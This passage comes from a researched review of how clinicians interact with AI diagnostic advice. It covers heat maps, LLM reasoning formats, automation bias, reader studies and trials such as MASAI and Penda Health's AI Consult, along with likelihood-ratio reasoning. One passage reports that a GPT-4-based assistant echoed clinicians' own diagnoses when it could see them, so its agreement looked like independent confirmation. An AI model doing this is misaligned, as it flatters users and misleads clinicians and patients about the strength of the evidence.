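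Participants assessed the first two cases without AI to establish a baseline. For the next six, they saw an AI model's ratings of the three diagnoses, and a randomly chosen half also saw heat maps. Three of these cases used a reasonably accurate model and three used a deliberately biased one. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and that heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

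| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of that loss (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore does not rule out that heat maps help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave a substantial part of the loss. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have.

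This result counts more strongly against heat maps than the ones about faithfulness, because here the maps showed the fault and participants still missed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had chosen explanations they considered obvious, with the model completely focused on irrelevant parts of the film, and had expected participants to notice. Participants may have missed the fault because they had to infer from a red patch over a bone that the model was using the patient's age. They were also younger than average, were not radiologists, and were answering an online survey with no patient at risk, so radiologists in a reading room might do better.

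The little evidence from specialists concerns ordinary performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Studies with more favorable results need to be checked for which cases they included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it cannot show whether explanations help anyone reject bad advice.

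### An experiment with written reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with text in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). 101 US radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses without any options to choose from.

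The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The rest received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with its mistakes left in. Of these, 24 got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 got a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 got step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
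|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the top answer | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.)

Step-by-step reasoning was also 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points better than the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. They suggest that a list of five seems complete to radiologists, so they stop looking for anything else.

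The last column of the table does not support the first of these conclusions very well. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning therefore did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors than seeing no explanation, and it looks protective only in comparison with the list.

The second column shows a more serious problem, because the format changed GPT-4's answers as well as their presentation. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 got 16 right with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the bare diagnosis and 13 with the top answer of the list. Each case is worth up to 5 percentage points of a radiologist's score. If the formats otherwise succeeded on the same cases, the three extra correct answers could account for all of the step-by-step format's advantage over the list, and the one extra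 answer for much of its advantage over the bare diagnosis. The list included the right diagnosis in 16 cases, but a radiologist who trusted the top answer would not have benefited in the three where it was ranked lower.

To separate the two effects, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. The differences between formats largely disappeared, and the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists diagnosed 94.0% of cases correctly with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI.

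The researchers reply that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the model's help mattered most. They also ran a regression on all 20 cases, controlling for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still performed better. That is a reasonable defence, but so few cases are not enough to fully separate the effect of the format from that of the answers. The restricted comparison is also weak. The group sizes and percentages imply that it included only eight cases, and radiologists' accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, so the comparison cannot show whether reasoning helps anyone catch an error.

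The same problem affects the alarming figures for the list. GPT-4's top answer was wrong in seven cases with the list and in four with step-by-step reasoning, so the two groups faced different errors, and some errors are more convincing than others. A better experiment would show every doctor the same diagnosis for each case, right or wrong, and vary only the explanation. Until someone runs it, a hospital has a decent reason to ask an LLM for step-by-step reasoning, because the answers may improve, but no good evidence that the reasoning will keep its doctors from being misled when the answer is wrong.

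### What each kind is good for

Explanations have at least three uses, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

| | Finding faults in the model | Checking the inputs | Justifying one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Good over many images, if testers confirm the suspicion | Can reveal an obvious problem, such as heat outside the body | Poor, though it shows where to look again |
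| Input weights | Good for inputs with a suspicious influence | Good | Poor, because the weights hide combinations and do not show causes |
| Similar past cases | Can reveal wrong labels, or films grouped by machine | Limited | Useful if the diagnoses are confirmed and the patients really are alike |
| Readable model | Very good | Very good | Good, if the model is accurate and its rule makes medical sense |
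| LLM's written reasoning | Poor, because it can leave out what influenced the answer | Good for facts the model misread or invented | Useful as an argument to check, but not as a record of how the model reached its answer |

Finding a model's faults is a job for developers and hospital testers because they can study hundreds of explanations and then run experiments, which a doctor with one heat map and ten minutes cannot do. For example, heat maps led DeGrave and colleagues to test the markers on their COVID-19 X-rays.

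A clinician can still use an explanation's weights to check the inputs. If an infection score is surprisingly high and the weights attribute most of it to temperature, she may find that a nurse entered 102 degrees Fahrenheit in a Celsius field. The weights don't have to be exact for this, as long as they direct her to the right input.

To justify a decision, a doctor needs evidence about the patient that does not depend on the software. If the pneumonia system highlights the lower right lung and she sees a shadow there, she can cite the shadow. If she sees nothing, the highlighting is no reason to prescribe antibiotics. She might still order a CT scan, because the system's flag makes pneumonia more likely even if she cannot see why.

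## Testing clinicians together with the system

The usual safeguard against an AI system's mistakes is that a clinician makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, and the US exemption for decision support assumes that professionals can review a recommendation for themselves. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, also says that "physicians have to be in the loop". But AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, points out that this arrangement relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Researchers can measure how many errors clinicians catch, and a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch them needs to know that number.

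### Wrong advice followed, right advice rejected

Two rates describe how well a clinician uses a system's advice: the share of the system's wrong answers that she adopts and the share of its right answers that she overrules.

Suppose a diagnostic system gives a yes-or-no answer for 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. If doctors follow half of its 100 wrong answers, they correct the other 50. If they also reject 10% of its right answers, they introduce 90 new errors. Doctors and system together are then right about 860 patients, or 86%, which is worse than the system's 90% alone. If the doctors reject only 3% of its right answers, they introduce 27 new errors, and together they are right about 923 patients.

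In general, if *a* is the system's accuracy, *w* the rate of wrong advice followed and *r* the rate of right advice rejected, then

accuracy of the pair = *a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

Review improves on the system only if (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) is greater than *a* × *r*. With a system that is 90% accurate, the share of errors that doctors catch has to be more than nine times the share of right answers they reject. With one that is 98% accurate, it has to be more than 49 times. (The formula counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. It also assumes a yes-or-no question, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still replace it with another wrong one.)

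Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as the system without seeing its advice, so measuring how often they follow wrong advice requires a baseline. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this baseline in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only about half. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where it was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. The best estimate of the harm from showing wrong suggestions is therefore the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant.

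Doctors also included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%), but those without it could not look anything up. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the research team's affiliations.

### How researchers test the pair

In a reader study, clinicians interpret stored cases with and without the AI, ideally weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Researchers choose the cases, so they can include many that the AI gets wrong. The drawback is that the clinicians know no patient is waiting for the result.

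Studies of LLMs more often use vignettes, which are short written cases. Researchers randomly assign doctors to work with or without the LLM, or give one group genuine advice and another group advice with planted errors. They have to plant errors because a good system makes too few to study. A doctor who reads six vignettes with a 90% accurate LLM would see fewer than one error on average. But doctors who see errors in half their cases may become more suspicious than they would be at work, or the planted errors may be more convincing than real ones. The results therefore don't measure how often harm occurs in practice.

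A trial with patients randomly assigns patients or clinicians to care with or without the system, then follows what happens to the patients. It is the only one of these designs that measures health. It usually reveals less about individual errors, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations were wrong.

### Wrong advice about images

In the best-known reader study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

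| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The first column implies that all three groups also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. If those percentages hold for the 28 right suggestions in the main set, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones 71%. The suggestions alone were right for 70%.

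Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much the wrong suggestions hurt compared with no suggestion. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) writes that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings in both conditions. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the result suggests that expertise can sometimes completely protect readers from being misled by the AI's false alarms.

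A missing flag can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect is close to that large in practice, a hospital cannot assume that its radiologists will find the cancers the software misses, even those they could have found unaided.

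In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI.

### Wrong advice from an LLM

Research on LLMs began with the opposite puzzle of why good advice helped so little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use conventional references, and one group could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored their lists of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps.

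Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck with their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but as Sánchez notes, the trial tested none of these explanations.

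Later results have been more favourable. LUMS, a university in Lahore, describes a trial in which 58 physicians in Pakistan scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. The physicians without AI scored much lower than Goh's control group, which left more room for improvement. Access to an LLM therefore greatly improves at least some doctors' performance on written cases.

That benefit depends on the advice being right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, while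 the other half were given recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

Physicians with genuine advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Only three of the six vignettes contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the vignettes that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference arose even though some physicians did not use the advice.

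The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent the problem. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, which leaves open whether half-wrong advice is worse than none.

### Recording one's own view first

A popular remedy is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 clinicians, a customized version of GPT-4 and the same vignettes that Goh and colleagues used. One group of 43 clinicians wrote down their answers before seeing the AI's, and the other 27 saw the AI's answers first. In both groups, the AI then compared each clinician's answers with its own, criticized each diagnosis and invited discussion.

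Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's answers scored 75%, then 82% after seeing them. Those who saw the AI's answers first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the groups was not significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The AI alone scored 87%, and nobody had planted errors in its answers, so clinicians who relied on it were usually relying on correct answers. This limits the evidence against having clinicians record their own view first, which should help most when the AI is wrong. The trial was not designed to test that situation.

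Some of the improvement from 75% to 82% may also have come from clinicians taking a second look at the case. After seeing the AI's answers, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

The trial also showed that the AI did not always analyse cases independently, as it was supposed to. When the clinician answered first, the AI had access to her answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time when she had answered first, compared with 3% when she had not. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Hospitals can avoid the problem by sending the LLM the patient's findings without the doctor's diagnosis.

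ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a stricter version of the same idea. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the case went to a conference of radiologists even if neither had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. The AI could not bias the first two readings, although it could still influence the conference.

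### Warnings and second models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the trial of 44 physicians, tested warnings about the accuracy of AI recommendations. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training received six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. Each displayed rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different model families.

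The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is the best direct evidence so far that a display can reduce the damage from wrong advice. It would be more useful if it were reported separately for cases with and without planted errors, because a warning that makes doctors reject more advice, right or wrong, could raise the average score in a trial where half the advice is wrong but lower it in a hospital where a tenth of the advice is wrong. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the coloured light together, so either could have produced the gain.

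Planted errors may be easier for a second model to notice than the mistakes LLMs make on their own. Suppose a second model checks the invented system's 1,000 answers, is also 90% accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It will disagree with 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its warnings are justified and only 10 errors pass without one. If both models learned from similar data and share half their mistakes, the second model will confirm 50 of the wrong answers. A hospital considering such a check should measure how often the two models are wrong about the same patients.

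Other remedies have less evidence behind them. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that systems display the probability of each output, that users learn how the system reasons, and that hospitals make sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. These suggestions are sensible, but his experiment did not test them. The evidence that explanations protect doctors is weak, as the previous section showed for heat maps and written reasoning.

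### Overruling a better system

All these remedies make doctors more sceptical, which is harmful if the system is usually right and they are not. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this argument in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. The essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate.

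Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that AI working alone will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, though they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Whyte replied by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Whyte may be right about what patients will accept, but the question does not address the data.

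The arithmetic supports the essay's argument when doctor and system work from the same information. If a system is right about 980 of 1,000 patients and a doctor rejects 2% of its right answers, she introduces about 20 errors, so she would have to catch nearly all of the system's 20 errors to match its accuracy. In the trials by Goh and Everett, the physicians and the LLM read the same text, and the LLM alone scored higher than the physicians who used it.

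A doctor at a bedside can have information that the software lacks. She may have felt a lump, noticed that the film belongs to another patient, or learned that the "new" cough is ten years old. Human review is likely to add most when she overrules the system for a reason like these, and least when she simply looks at the same film and has a different impression. This is a reason to narrow human review, but the doctor would still have real work to do and would need to keep her skills. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group and covered only the three months before and after the introduction, so other changes could explain the drop.

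The two rates also miss some effects of the advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when a system is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a valuable test because of it. Trials with patients can detect such effects.

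### MASAI, a trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women.

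The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include cancers that screening missed, so their rate is a better test than the number of cancers found. The first row below comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
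| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading is not much worse than reading without AI, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates with AI to those without was 0.88, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 stays within that limit. This does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes a modest increase. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI.

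Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% for the AI group. It was higher with AI mainly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared during the follow-up period. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm.

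An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra cancers detected suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The final results fit this view, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began. But Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have done harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

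These figures already include the effect of any automation bias among the Swedish radiologists, and the overall result was still good. That is more reassuring than any reader study could be, at least for this software in this programme. The trial cannot show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone.

### An LLM adviser in Kenyan clinics

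The largest trial of an LLM adviser with real patients in this area took place at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, run by the company Penda Health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. The officers in the trial saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025.

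AI Consult combined two of the remedies above. The officer entered her notes in the usual record system, and GPT-4o checked them in the background. A green light meant no issues, yellow meant minor ones and red meant a critical concern. The officer could read the suggestions, copy parts of them into the record, or ignore them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

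The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. This range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so the trial did not establish whether the AI was beneficial.

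The notes did improve. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing who had used the AI, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with it. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Agweyu and colleagues consider this strong evidence of better care, but their other measures make that less clear. Officers with the AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to recognize malnutrition in children, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Since officers could copy the AI's text, some of the improvement may be in how the notes were written rather than in the care patients received.

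The trial also provides a rare measurement of how often clinicians reject correct advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. Even if all 82 of the less sound alerts were among the 232 that officers ignored, they ignored at least 150 sound ones, or 16% of the sound alerts. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which must include many where they followed the alert only partly. Failure to use good advice seems to have been a bigger problem in these clinics than acceptance of bad advice.

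Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda Health. OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical help but had no part in the analysis.

### Why fewer errors may not mean better health

An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, which Agweyu and colleagues cite, found that a nearly identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. But patients in the later trial did not clearly recover better. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that this is because much of primary care deals with common conditions that get better by themselves, so even a meaningful improvement in reasoning may change outcomes very little.

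Even an adviser that halves clinicians' errors can have only a small effect on the rate of treatment failure. Suppose clinicians make an error with 100 of every 1,000 patients, and one error in 20 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, causing 5 failures. Another 15 failures are unavoidable, so the failure rate is 2%, as in Kenya. Halving the errors prevents 2.5 failures and lowers the rate to 1.75%. A trial would need roughly 46,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, and more if it randomly assigned clinicians instead of patients. The Kenyan trial was large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have required the adviser to prevent half of all failures.

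Rare successes also barely change such an average. Michigan Public reports that an AI tool alerted a clinical officer named Njeri to a possible heart defect in an infant. She says that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The tool may have made an enormous difference to that family, but the case counts as at most one failure avoided among thousands of visits, and 14 days might be too short for it to count at all.

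Health care quality researchers have long distinguished the process of care, such as whether a doctor made the right diagnosis, from its outcome. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, uses this distinction to urge caution about the *JAMA* essay's prediction. Process measures show changes sooner and need fewer patients, so trials will keep using them. They are most convincing when a good treatment exists and the diagnosis determines whether the patient gets it. If the AI correctly diagnoses a cold, for example, the patient's outcome may be no different.

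### What a trial report should include

Two checklists help readers judge studies like these. DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) covers small, early studies in live care, before a full trial. Researchers who use it should describe who used the system and how, what errors and safety problems occurred, and how often users departed from its recommendations. CONSORT-AI (Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, including the exact version of the system, how staff selected its inputs and handled poor ones, and how its output affected decisions.

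Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI. They report the GPT-4o release and its settings. They also disclose that a configuration error briefly let some officers in the comparison group use AI Consult, which affected 45 visits.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether clinicians catch a system's errors unless it is reported separately for right and wrong advice. If a hypothetical system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and doctors overrule it in 100, they may have corrected every error, or they may have missed them all and changed 100 right answers to wrong ones. Agreement is 90% either way, but the combined accuracy of doctors and system is 100% in the first case and 80% in the second.

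## Disputing a single recommendation

A doctor who doubts an AI recommendation has to work out how much it should change her mind, what to check, and whether it would help to ask a colleague or, if the system is an LLM, to argue with it.

### How far one flag should change an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result points towards disease. For a flag, it is the share of sick patients the system flags divided by the share of healthy patients it flags. For the invented system:

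likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

likelihood ratio of no flag = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11

The doctor converts her own estimate into odds, multiplies them by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose she examines a young man with a cough, no fever and clear-sounding lungs, and gives him a 2% chance of pneumonia. The odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. A flag multiplies them by 9 to give 0.18, a probability of 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 16%. For an older woman with a fever and breathlessness, she might start at 30%.

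| Doctor's estimate before the result | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 79% | 5% |

The same flag is probably a false alarm for the man and probably correct for the woman. If the system does not flag her, she still has about a one in twenty chance of pneumonia, which may be too high to send a frail patient home without further examination.

The positive predictive value is calculated the same way, but uses the average frequency of the disease instead of the doctor's estimate for one patient. The figure of 9 is an average over all flags, so a score just above the cut-off is weaker evidence than one far above it, even if the screen shows the same message for both.

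Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio only works if the doctor's estimate and the system's output rest on different evidence. Suppose the doctor's 30% estimate for the woman came partly from a faint shadow on the film. The system read the same film and probably responded to the same shadow. Among patients with such a shadow, it might flag 95% of those with pneumonia and 80% of those without. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, and the flag raises the probability only from 30% to 34%. If the doctor multiplied the odds by 9 and arrived at 79%, she would be counting the shadow twice.

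Nobody publishes likelihood ratios for every such subgroup. The practical solution is for the doctor to estimate the probability of disease from the history and examination before looking at the film or the AI's output. This doesn't help if the system also processes her note, because its input then includes her suspicion.

### Checking a doubtful output

Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, call disagreement between clinician and system "a diagnostic signal". They want the clinician to check the output against evidence that does not come from the system, however fluent or confident it seems. Their framework draws on 21 sources and nobody has yet tested it with patients, but most of the checks are ones a doctor would make after a surprising blood test. For the young man with the flagged film,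 they could go as follows:

1. Check the inputs. The doctor confirms that the film is his, that it is today's, and that nothing is cut off. With an LLM, the input is whatever text somebody typed or pasted. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), two models were perfectly consistent across 52 scenarios and reworded versions of them. But irrelevant, plausible-sounding additions changed ChatGPT's diagnosis in 30% of the altered scenarios and Gemini's in 40%. If the text contains such details, she can delete them and run the case again.

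2. Check that the patient fits the intended use. He is an adult with a cough, he is not on a ventilator, and he stood at the fixed X-ray machine. If a technician had X-rayed him in bed, the ratio of 9 would not apply.

3. Ask what finding would change the answer. A fever or crackling sounds in the lung would make pneumonia more likely, and a mark that was already there last year would make it less likely. An LLM can suggest such findings, and the doctor can then look for them.

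4. Look for evidence the system did not have. The system read one film. The doctor can open his previous one, listen to his chest again or order a blood test. If last year's film has the same mark in the same place, the mark is probably a scar and the flag has a harmless explanation.

5. Get a second opinion if the stakes justify it. A radiologist should read the film before hearing what the doctor or the system concluded, or the opinion will not be independent. Trainee family doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, still preferred to discuss very uncertain cases with experienced colleagues, whose judgment they generally trusted more than an LLM's output.

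6. Decide. If the doctor would prescribe antibiotics at a 20% chance of pneumonia, the flag alone is not enough. A further test is worthwhile if it could move the patient across that line. Suppose a CT scan has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It would raise his 16% to about 78% or lower it to about 1%. For a man who is otherwise well, a phone call in two days might be more proportionate.

7. Record the reason for the decision.

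In an emergency, the doctor may have time for only the first two checks. She then has to consider whether wrongly following the recommendation or wrongly rejecting it would do more harm. If a stroke alarm might be right and waiting could destroy brain tissue, she should start the urgent work-up and dispute the alarm while the work-up is under way.

### Defer, overrule or call a second doctor

Ethicists have proposed general rules for when a doctor's judgment still differs from the system's recommendation. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) groups these rules into three positions and tests them on an invented case.

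A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. The patient has kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut, so blood thinners are risky. PE-TER, an imaginary system that performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give no blood thinners and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines do not settle the question. This dispute is harder than one about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, because the diagnosis is not in question, only the treatment.

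Some philosophers would have Dr. Parker defer to the system and give the patient the full dose. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with a superior system's, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Grote and Berens find deference reasonable because developers have probably trained the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

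Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated, and that PE-TER lacks information Dr. Parker has. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard about the patient's bad experience with blood thinners. The point about inflated claims became weaker later in 2026, when the two *Science* studies found that AI diagnosed written cases better than generalist doctors did. The point about missing information holds however accurate the system is.

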